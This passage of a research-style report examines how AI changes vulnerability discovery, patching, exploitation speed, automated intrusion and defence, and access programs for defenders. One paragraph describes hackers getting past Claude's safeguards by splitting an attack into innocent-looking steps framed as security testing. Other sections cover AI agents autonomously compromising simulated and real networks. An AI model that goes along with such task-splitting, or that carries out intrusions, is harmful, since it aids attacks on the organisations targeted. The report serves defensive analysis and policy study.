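| Model rated them serious | 6,202 |
| People checked them | 1,752 |
| Real flaws | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
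| Serious on inspection | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |
| Reported to maintainers as serious, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The false-positive rate among the checked flaws was therefore 9.4 percent, though more than a third were false or less serious than the model had estimated. flyingpenguin (2026), a critic of the project, points out that the 90.6 percent true-positive rate covers only the checked flaws and that outsiders can't reproduce it because Anthropic has withheld the data. The checks also covered only flaws that the model had rated serious, so the rate among the other 16,800 or so is unknown.

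One project's own review was much less favorable. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, accepted only one of five flaws that Mythos initially reported as "confirmed," according to AppSec Adventures' *The First CVE Wave* (2026). Five reports about one heavily examined program don't outweigh a sample of 1,752, but they show that maintainers may be stricter than outside reviewers.

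AI makes finding flaws much faster, but people still do much of the work of confirming them. When Mythos Preview finds a flaw, Anthropic or an outside firm reproduces it, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the maintainers. These maintainers, often volunteers, were already receiving many poor AI-generated reports. Linus Torvalds tightened the rules for submissions to the Linux kernel to keep such reports manageable (Harper, 2026, *AI Helps Microsoft Smash Patch Tuesday Record With 570 Security Fixes*). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly.

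### Writing and testing a patch

In the final of DARPA's competition, the AI systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and repaired 43 of the 63 planted flaws. They did less well with the 18 real flaws, producing 11 patches, all for Java programs. They produced none for the six flaws in C, an older language that much basic software uses.

An AI model can draft a repair in minutes, but a maintainer has to decide whether it removes the flaw without breaking something else. Anthropic reports that maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Companies repairing their own code have moved faster. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that uses Claude Opus 4.7 to find flaws and suggest fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster because they didn't have to go through volunteer maintainers and the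 usual process for reporting flaws to outsiders. The flaws may also have been easier to repair, but the difference suggests that how people organize the work affects the speed at least as much as the model does.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted 27 patches by July 21 for 1,611 findings in open-source software with a 90-day disclosure deadline (*1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, 2026). That is fewer than the 97 patches that eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) reported from Anthropic's dashboard two months earlier, so the counts must cover different findings or miss some patches. On either count, maintainers had repaired only a small share.

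A patch also needs testing on the systems that will run it. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* (2026) recounts that Microsoft had to issue an emergency update in September 2026 to repair what that month's security fixes had broken. In November, a bug in a July update took Microsoft 365 down for about 80 percent of its customers. The bug had no visible effect until the system came under heavier load than in the original tests. An AI system can run more tests, but not under conditions that nobody thought to include.

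Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues in a blog post that this problem makes AI less useful to defenders than to attackers (covered in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker can easily tell whether an exploit works and loses little if it fails, while a bad patch can shut down the business it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it. This argument applies best to changes on live systems and is weaker for the search for flaws, because a false alarm wastes a developer's time but doesn't disrupt a business.

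### The race that a patch starts

A software patch "provides a roadmap to the bug" (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*), because anyone can compare the new version of a program with the old one, see what changed and work out what was wrong. Security researchers call a flaw an N-day once it is public. The patch gap is the time from the patch's release until all affected machines have it.

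Xiao and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested how quickly Mythos Preview could follow that roadmap. The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* reports that the model developed exploits for 18 of 21 Microsoft flaws, the first in 31 minutes, for less than $2,000 each. For eight flaws, the exploits could give an attacker greater control of a machine, and the model finished all eight within 18 hours. According to SecurityWeek, Windows updates typically take seven days to reach 90 percent of an organization's managed computers, and forced restarts come only on day 11. Anthropic adds that an attacker would need to do more work to turn these exploits into a real campaign.

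Weaker models can also shorten the time it takes to turn a patch into a working exploit. In May, a security team used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to study a patch for Drupal, a system for running websites. The team had a working exploit after 51 minutes, though a researcher had to step in when the model got stuck. SC Media's commentary *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* estimates that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days.

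How much a faster exploit helps attackers depends on how quickly a target patches. Suppose each unpatched machine has the same chance of receiving the update on any given day. This table shows the share of machines still exposed when the exploit is ready:

| Time for half the machines to get the patch | Exposed if the exploit takes 14 days | Exposed if it takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 4% | 79% |
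| 14 days | 50% | 95% |
| 87 days | 89% | 99% |

The slowest organization was already almost fully exposed, so faster exploits hardly change its position. The fastest one loses most of the protection it got from patching quickly. It still patches within days, which limits how long an attacker can use the exploit, but it now needs other protection until then. The Drupal commentary recommends restricting access to the affected part of a program or turning a feature off until the patch is ready to install. That can be much quicker than patching, if somebody has the authority to do it.

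### How fast attackers and defenders move

Published estimates of how long attackers take to exploit a new flaw range from 3 to 242 days, mostly because they count different flaws. The security company Rapid7 (2026) measured how long serious flaws took to reach the list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) used records of attacks on servers running the company's software. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) included every flaw that VulnCheck first learned was being exploited in the first half of 2026, however old the flaw was. *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old* (Heaton, 2026) used CISA's entire list.

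| Source | Flaws counted | Time from publication to known exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid7 | High and critical severity, 2025 | Median 5.0 days, down from 8.5 |
| CrowdSec | 332, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 36% within a day, 85% within 30 days |
| Garrity | 495, first half of 2026 | Median 80 days, down from 120 in 2025 |
| Heaton | 1,732, all years | Median 242 days |

The most recent figure is also from Rapid7. In the third quarter of 2026, high-severity flaws were exploited an average of three days after disclosure, and 71 percent of exploitation started in the first week, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). A sample of recent flaws always gives a short time, because a flaw published last month has had only a month in which to be exploited. CISA's full list gives a long time partly because attackers keep returning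 to old flaws. Defenders have to prepare for both quick attacks on new flaws and continued attacks on old ones.

These series suggest that exploitation is getting faster, but the evidence that AI is responsible is weak. In Garrity's data, the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9 percent in 2025 to 23.4 percent in the first half of 2026. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, close to his figures for 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). If attackers were using AI to turn most new patches into exploits, that number should have risen sharply.

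Estimates of patching speed vary just as widely:

- The credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to exploit and 107 days for the rest, using February 2026 data from Bitsight. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026) notes that both speeds may have changed since.
- Microsoft's data show a median of about two weeks for Windows workstations, more than a month for Windows servers and more than a year for some network appliances, such as firewalls, according to Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities*.
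- Synack, a security testing company, reported that its customers' average repair time fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, as described in Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026).
- In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 900 organizations, 9 percent said they repaired serious flaws within 24 hours and 74 percent said it took one to seven days. SC Media's *Most organizations that miss 24-hour patch window report breaches* names the sponsor, a company that sells protection for unpatched software.

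The survey's answers are hard to reconcile with Moody's figure of 87 days. Organizations may have described their policies or their most urgent repairs, and left out machines they don't know they have. Detectify, which scans its customers' internet-facing systems, found that 86 to 97 percent of the serious flaws open on one day, depending on the region, had been there for more than 90 days. This overstates the typical delay, because a one-day snapshot misses many flaws that are repaired quickly. But Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026) also reports that consumer-goods companies repaired 46.2 percent of flaws within 90 days of detection, the highest share of any sector, while public bodies repaired 8.3 percent, the lowest. Detectify's chief executive attributes the public sector's result to old equipment, divided ownership, slow procurement and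 too few specialists, none of which a better flaw-finding model would fix.

Organizations can cope with slow patching by repairing the most dangerous flaws first. Microsoft estimates that attackers have used only about 2,000 of the nearly 383,000 flaws disclosed since 1999. The rate is low partly because writing an exploit used to take so much skilled work. Microsoft had rated exploitation "unlikely" or "less likely" for 14 of the flaws in the Anthropic experiment. If exploits become easy enough to write, these ratings will be a poorer guide to which patches can wait.

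### Record patches without a matching rise in attacks

In late 2025, Microsoft was repairing around 100 flaws a month. It repaired 570 in July 2026, 974 in September, and more than 1,400 in October, which was more than in all of 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs*, 2026). The company gives much of the credit to an internal AI system that searches its code and filters out false alarms before engineers take over. Microsoft repaired another 1,093 flaws in November, bringing the year's total to more than 5,100 (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

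Reports of software flaws have also surged across the industry. Each publicly cataloged flaw gets an identifier called a CVE. By early December, organizations had assigned more than 95,000 CVEs in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), about twice the 48,244 published in 2025. At midyear, the security association FIRST had expected about 66,000 for the whole year.

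AI accounts for only some of this growth. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* (2026) reports that FIRST also attributes it to a 449 percent rise in security advisories on the code-sharing site GitHub and to VulnCheck's work through a backlog of flaws that had no identifier. More organizations can now issue identifiers, too. Some of the new records describe flaws that people already knew about, so the growth in CVEs overstates how much more defenders are finding.

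Martin reported on September 22 that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Later data are mostly consistent with this. Rapid7 counted 43 newly exploited serious flaws in the third quarter, against about 40 in the second, even though disclosures of serious flaws in the second quarter were double those of a year earlier. As of Krebs on Security's November report, CISA had added only 217 flaws to its list of exploited flaws that year.

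One figure from December points the other way. Help Net Security's columnist writes that "exploits are up 70%" from 2025, but doesn't say whether "exploits" means flaws used in attacks or published exploit code. AI has inflated the amount of supposed exploit code online. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, Peterson (2026) found that fake AI-written exploits now commonly appear for prominent flaws and that many code repositories presented as exploits don't contain one.

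Garrity also found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3 percent, about the same as the overall rate. This suggests that AI isn't mainly finding unusually dangerous flaws. The comparison can't show how much AI helps attackers, because the sample includes only reported flaws, and an attacker who finds a zero-day with AI doesn't claim credit for it.

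The relative calm may have several causes. Developers have restricted access to the most capable models, and exploitation often comes to light months or years after a flaw is published. Attackers may also have little need for new flaws. In 43.9 percent of the incidents Rapid7 investigated in 2025, the intruder got in through a valid account with weak or missing multi-factor authentication. Finding more software flaws gives attackers and defenders little help with those break-ins. The record through late 2026 is therefore encouraging, but it is weak evidence about what will happen once more attackers have models like Mythos Preview.

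### Whether the flaws will run out

Some defenders expect to win in the long run because a program contains a limited number of flaws. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which it repaired in version 150. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said defenders could "finally find them all," according to Build Fast with AI. That outcome would match the defensive phase of Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling model.

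Firefox hasn't reached that point yet. Version 160, released in November, fixed almost 100 more vulnerabilities, about half of them high-severity. That is fewer than the earlier 271, but Mozilla now releases versions every two weeks, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. The new fixes would support Holley's prediction only if they came from a shrinking backlog, and they could instead have come from better tools or recently written code.

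The main obstacle is still new code. Companies "are building more software than ever, so we are exposing ourselves more," as Jeremy D'Hoinne of the consultancy Gartner says in The Straits Times' *The war between businesses and hackers enters a perilous new era*. AI writes much of this new code. But developers can run the best available model on new code before anyone else can attack it, which was never possible for old code already in use. If they did this routinely, fewer new flaws might reach users even as the amount of code grew.

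Cost may limit how thoroughly defenders can find and repair flaws. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, argues that each use of the most powerful AI capabilities increasingly requires a lot of computation. A defender may be unable to afford that for its whole attack surface, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. This is a serious problem for a company with a lot of private code, but less so for widely used software, where a single search and repair can protect millions of users and many organizations could share the cost.

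AI repair is least likely to help devices that nobody updates. According to Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti, 44 percent of the flaws exploited in 2026 were in remote management tools or edge devices, the equipment that connects a network to the internet. Some of these are the network appliances that Microsoft found can go unpatched for more than a year. Cisco Talos (2026) found that 46 percent of the flaws listed as exploited by midyear dated from 2025 or earlier. In September, decoy servers tracked by Zero Day Clock were still recording attempts to exploit flaws published in 2017 and 2018.

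Owners often have reasons not to update old systems. In Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks says that power plants and water systems may go years without updates because changing one part could cause failures elsewhere. Better flaw-finding can make these systems less safe, since attackers can learn from each published patch about a flaw that the owner won't repair. Microsoft is about to end regular support for Windows Server 2016. Customers who keep running it without paying for extended updates will get no more repairs, but attackers can still study the patches for newer versions that share its code.

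## Stopping intrusions that run at machine speed

An attacker who gets in through an unpatched flaw usually still has to find passwords, move to other machines and gain an administrator's privileges before they can steal or encrypt much. Human hackers used to do most of this by hand, which gave defenders some time to notice them. AI agents can now do much of it without waiting for a person.

### What attackers' AI has done

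The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs and averaging 22 steps per run. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before. Two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, complete nearly all 32 steps on average (The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*).

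These networks were much easier to attack than a well-run company's. The models started with access to the network, and there were no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of a later model, found that Astra succeeded in every simulated network attack in one set of short tasks, compared with 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score on evasion tasks barely changed, from 51 percent for Sol to 52 percent for Astra, and Astra didn't succeed against fully hardened targets.

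The first prominent real case became public in November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organizations. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) reports Anthropic's estimate that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and people stepped in only a handful of times per attempt. The hackers got around the model's safeguards by splitting the job into small, innocent-looking steps and presenting them as security testing. They breached only a few targets, and Claude sometimes made up passwords that didn't work.

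In July 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still hadn't seen a real intrusion in which every stage was autonomous, according to SecurityWeek. That month, a developer released ARTEX, a free program that directs several AI agents and was supposedly meant for authorized security testing. Criminals and spies soon adopted it. In November, the FBI warned that some ARTEX intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours (Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*). The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*), so the relative calm Martin described that month may already have ended.

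Most known attempts failed. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* describes a Chinese espionage group that used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations and compromised at least nine. In another campaign, attackers who had breached a backup service tried to enter more than 2,250 of its customers' systems and got into at least 162. Both breach counts are minimums, since victims may not have noticed or reported a breach. But even a success rate of 5 or 7 percent is worthwhile for an attacker if each attempt costs little.

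### How long defenders have

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, argues in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that fast automated attacks are not new. A language model is very slow compared with SQL Slammer, a self-copying program that in 2003 doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable one in under ten minutes.

After breaking in, attackers still moved through the network largely by hand. Hutchins cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that criminals in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to get from their first foothold to another machine or to higher privileges. The fastest took 27 seconds. The average had been falling since before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't fully explain the decline. ARTEX's three hours can't be compared directly with the 29 minutes because they include time before the attacker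 has a foothold.

Hutchins's account of where defenders lose time still holds up, though he wrote before the FBI's warning and his claim that AI-run attacks were extremely rare now looks dated. Software raises an alert, an analyst checks it, managers review the incident, and often another department has to approve and carry out the response. This can take days. If the response alone takes 30 minutes, the average attacker gets away even when an AI system reads the alert instantly.

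He proposes letting ordinary security software act immediately on alerts that are rarely false, such as one for an attempt to copy stored passwords. The software would disconnect the machine and lock the account, which most such products can already do without generative AI. Staff can reconnect a machine after a false alarm, but they can't undo the encryption of a whole network. He also wants organizations to put valuable passwords where an intruder can't reach them, because this protection works however fast the intruder moves.

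### Why defense is harder to automate

Dave Chismon's argument that AI helps attackers more than defenders applies to live intrusions as well as patches. In his September 2026 blog post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, he points out that defenders often can't clearly tell whether they have succeeded. If an agent blocks traffic and no attack follows, the block may have worked, or nobody may have been attacking.

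A bad firewall rule, like a bad patch, can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Martin reports that Chismon thinks some board members would see little difference between an outage caused by an attacker and one caused by their own defenders. Requiring a person to approve each action prevents some of these outages but slows the response to an intrusion.

Chismon suggests judging whether an action is safe to automate by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Disconnecting one office laptop does well on all five. It affects one machine, interrupts one person's work, rarely stops anything essential, has predictable effects and is easy to undo. Disconnecting a hospital's medication server is just as easy to undo, but it fails on impact and criticality. A new rule on the main firewall is also easy to remove, but it reaches the whole organization and may have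 unexpected effects.

The safest tasks are those in which AI only advises a person, such as summarizing reports of new threats. Letting AI act requires evidence that the action is low-risk. One of Chismon's research questions, reported in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, is whether AI could examine a program and identify every network connection it could ever make. A defender who knew that could block all other connections without breaking the program. The NCSC is planning its own AI-based defense program, Cyber Shield, so Chismon's warning is about what is ready now.

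Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that attackers can't safely leave agents unsupervised either. If an attacker's agent hits the wrong target or leaves evidence, its operator may go to prison, whereas an engineer whose agent breaks a connection faces an internal review (Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*). The threat of prison restrains criminals whom the police can reach much more than state hackers working in their own country. Krell recommends approving classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance. Hutchins's automatic quarantine would be one of them, and for most laptops it would pass Chismon's tests too.

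### Trials of automated response

The best independent evidence comes from Sweden. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) built a network of 37 machines with simulated employees and attacked it for two hours with an automated tool. Defenders could shut down a machine or cut it off from other parts of the network. The defenders' score combined the harm from the attack with the disruption from taking machines out of service.

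A simple program that acted on every alert stopped the attack but caused a large loss of service. An agent trained by trial and error in a simulator also stopped it, with a lower combined loss. Five people experienced in reading security logs had the lowest combined loss because they handled false alarms better. But the group was small, and the two-hour attack gave them time to think. They might not have done as well against an attacker who needed only minutes.

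False alarms do so much damage because harmless events far outnumber attacks. If a company's software checks 50,000 harmless events a day and mistakes 1 percent of them for attacks, it raises 500 false alarms. If each one disconnects a machine, the defense itself causes an outage. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) tested automated defenders on a simulated version of the Swedish network and found that 1 percent rates of false alarms and missed attacks significantly lowered their scores. Changing the attacker's strategy or entry point had no significant effect.

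Those trained defenders were specialized programs, whereas *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents as both attackers and defenders. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which builds such agents, so their results need independent confirmation. An AI attacker that had captured every target on two test networks, of 6 and 30 machines, captured none against the most effective arrangement of AI defenders. On a military-style network, it had taken all 16 machines but took none once the network was defended. On a company-style network, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier pace and cut the number of compromised machines by 45 percent.

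A smaller model defending the company-style network detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one. But it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. This supports Hutchins's view that detection is only part of the problem. The lockout is also an example of the harmful defensive action that worries Chismon.

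*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports a more even result from 23 contests between AI attackers and defenders. The defenders patched 54.3 percent of vulnerabilities, while the attackers gained initial access in 28.3 percent of cases. The difference was no longer statistically significant once defenders had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion. Twenty-three contests are too few to establish that the two sides were equal, but the result suggests that counting patches alone overstates how well defenders perform.

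### How many layers are enough

Defenders can also set up barriers in advance that don't depend on reacting quickly and correctly. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks how many barriers defenders would need if AI let attackers make enormous numbers of attempts. Attempts are already cheap with some models. A full-length run on AISI's 32-step network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that got less far (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

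In Lohn's model, *n* is the number of layers, *p* is the chance that an attempt gets past any one of them, and *N* is the number of attempts. The chance of at least one breach is

*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ

Here *p*ⁿ is the chance that one attempt beats every layer. The five-layer network considered earlier is the case with *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 5. The table uses *p* = 0.43, a hypothetical value that makes each layer quite weak:

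| Layers | Attempts the network can face before the risk of a breach reaches 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 5 |
| 15 | about 315 |
| 20 | about 21,000 |
| 25 | about 1.5 million |

Each added layer multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by about 2.3, so going from 10 layers to 25 offsets a roughly 300,000-fold increase in attacks. If this is close to right, AI attackers gain much less from scale than the phrase "machine speed" suggests. But Lohn acknowledges that extra layers can slow systems down, annoy users and cost money, and a badly configured layer can cause the kind of outage Chismon describes.

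The result also depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose one attempt in a million finds a weakness that opens every layer at once, such as an administrator's password that works everywhere. The chance of a breach after 1.5 million attempts then rises from 0.1 percent to about 78 percent, and adding 25 more layers would hardly reduce it. An organization in this position should look for the shared weakness before buying another security product.

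Shared weaknesses like this are common. Many organizations use single sign-on, in which one login opens many systems. In TechRadar's *How AI is reshaping the economics of cyberattacks and defense*, an executive at the security company Dream describes AI agents that compromised 85 government accounts in Asia and used 84 of them to move through a single sign-on system. Hutchins finds that many networks have reused administrator passwords or accounts with far more access than they need.

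Lohn also assumes that the attempts are independent. That may overstate the threat for now, because a defense that stops one copy of a worm usually stops every copy. The FBI found that most ARTEX operators it examined used Chinese models, particularly one family of cheap DeepSeek models. A thousand attempts by similar agents may amount to far fewer than a thousand different attacks, but if one attempt succeeds, many others probably will too.

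### Relative speed and deliberate delay

Layers of defense can protect a network even if an attacker can eventually get past every one, provided they delay the attacker long enough for someone to notice. Lohn models this with *λ*, the rate at which the defender detects an attacker at each layer, and *τ*, the time the attacker takes to get past each layer. The attacker's chance of passing all *n* layers undetected is e^(−*λτn*).

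If both sides become twice as fast, *λ* doubles and *τ* halves, so the chance stays the same. Faster attackers can still make more attempts, but Lohn shows that a modest number of extra layers compensates for this. With *λτ* at 1, about 14 extra layers would offset a million-fold increase in the speed of both sides.

A change in relative speed matters much more. With ten layers and *λτ* at 1, an attacker has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through. If attackers became twice as fast and detection didn't improve, *λτ* would fall to 0.5 and the chance would rise roughly 150-fold, to about 1 in 150. The defender would need 20 layers to restore the original odds. If attackers became ten times as fast, the chance with ten layers would be 37 percent.

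Lohn doubts that AI will speed up every part of an attack this much. Software already scans networks automatically, email scammers have to wait for a person to respond, and stolen files travel no faster than the network allows. Attackers also often move slowly to avoid setting off alerts.

Defenders can slow attackers further by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting file transfer speeds, or locking accounts. These measures increase *τ* even when defenders don't know who the attacker is. A half-hour wait before a new administrator account becomes active would barely inconvenience an honest employee, but it would last longer than the average criminal's entire 29-minute advance. The NCSC's advice on ARTEX includes limits on requests per account and challenges that block automated visitors (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*).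 These delays work best on actions that people rarely need to do in a hurry.

### Attackers that learn

An attacker that remembers which layers it has beaten needs far fewer attempts. In Lohn's model, it fails about *n*(1 − *p*)/*p* times before it gets past every layer. With *p* at 0.43 and 25 layers, that is about 33 failures, whereas an attacker that started over each time would need about 1.5 billion attempts on average. The agents Dream describes worked this way. When an approach failed, they looked up techniques suited to the target's software and tried again, launching twelve waves of attacks in four days.

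Defenders can still win if they catch the attacker before it finishes learning. In one of Lohn's examples, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers of defense. Each attempt on a layer has a 5 percent chance of success and a 5 percent chance of detection. When the defender detects an attacker, it repairs everything that attacker had broken. Lohn calculates a less than 5 percent chance that any of the attackers gets through.

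That figure is too optimistic because it assumes every attacker needs the average number of attempts. Among 100,000 attackers, some will need fewer, and they are more likely to get through undetected. When success and detection are equally likely on each attempt, an attacker has roughly even odds of beating a layer before the defender notices. About 1 in 22,000 attackers would then get past all 15 layers, so the chance of at least one breach is about 99 percent. The defender would need 22 layers to bring that risk below 5 percent, or 38 if the chance of detection fell by half. Lohn's general point still holds, since a fairly small number of extra layers makes up for a very large number of attackers, but the defender can tolerate much less poor detection than the original example implies.

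Lohn's model is also too pessimistic because it ignores how detecting one attacker helps protect against others. Changing a stolen password or repairing a flaw shuts out everyone who was relying on it. Defenders can also make it harder for an agent to learn. The NCSC recommends removing from error messages any details that an agent could use to plan its next move. It also suggests planting fake credentials where no legitimate user would look, so that an agent that tries them wastes attempts and reveals its presence.

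## Who gets the shared technology first

Extra layers of defense, waiting periods, fake credentials and repairs all take time to put in place. A defender who gets a powerful AI model some months before attackers do can use that time to find and fix the weaknesses the model could exploit. When attackers get the same model, they find less to exploit. The order of access can therefore shift the balance even if both sides end up with identical tools.

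### Differential access

Differential access means giving defenders a capability earlier or more fully than others. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) trace the term to their 2025 report and divide the strategy into managing access, which keeps a dangerous capability away from attackers, and promoting access, which gets it to defenders in a form they can use. They think developers have made more progress on managing access than on promoting it.

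Differential access lets some people use a new capability for defense while others wait, usually for a limited time. Secrecy and bans can slow attackers down, but they don't help defenders prepare. A developer that keeps the capability secret also keeps it from the hospitals and software makers that need protection, and a ban forbids anyone to build or use it.

The time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability is sometimes called an adaptation buffer. Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that lengthening it has drawbacks. Useful products reach the public later, outsiders have trouble checking a developer's claims about a model they can't use, and the divide between organizations with access and those without grows.

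### Mythos Preview and Daybreak

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to participants in Project Glasswing. Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic later invited about 150 more organizations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

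The main criterion was how many people depend on an organization's software. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every customer who installs the update gets the fix. Early users such as Mozilla found and fixed many flaws in their own software, while volunteer maintainers struggled to keep up with the reports they received.

OpenAI admits more organizations to its program, Daybreak, and gives them different levels of access. Most start with Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI describes as access to its general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, such as finding flaws, analyzing malicious software and checking patches. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity, for tasks such as proving that a flaw can be exploited. It requires separate approval, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

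OpenAI considers an applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the intended use, the risks, and whether the applicant can strengthen security for others when deciding whom to admit. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* quotes the company as acknowledging that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, "whether from misuse or misalignment." OpenAI monitors approved users and requires them to make legal attestations about their work.

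Astra, which OpenAI released in September, has tighter limits. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classifies it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and develop new ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The public can use Astra for other work, but OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers first and then to Daybreak Blue users. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would have full access at first.

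By then, 2,000 organizations and workspaces had approval to use Daybreak. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, which the company wants recipients to use within six months. Water and electricity providers, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers have priority. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI had already offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits and technical help. Their staff used the models to review code and settings, develop patches and confirm that the fixes worked, without interrupting the water supply. OpenAI gives no count of flaws repaired or attacks prevented, so it is hard to tell how much this improved their security.

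The two companies have made different trade-offs between reach and control. Suppose each admitted organization has a 0.1 percent chance of letting an attacker use its account. The chance of at least one such breach is about 5 percent with 50 organizations and 86 percent with 2,000. Such a breach is less serious than the theft of a model, because the developer can close the account when it notices. But a wide program depends much more on monitoring than a narrow one.

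### How long the head start lasts

The developer of a closed model can refuse or remove users, but it loses that power if it publishes the model's parameters. Researchers can therefore estimate defenders' head start by measuring how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short cyber tasks, it performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated network attacks, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Its internal tests of open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

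Other measurements come from Epoch AI, a research organization, and from Lyptus Research, whose study The Decoder covered. Epoch AI compares models on a general capability index, and its *Open-weight models* includes a later comparison of cyber skills only.

| Measurement | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
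| Lyptus Research, 291 cyber tasks, 2026 | about 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber capability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking, because each comes from a different set of tests. The best evidence for a shorter lag is AISI's comparison with its own earlier results.

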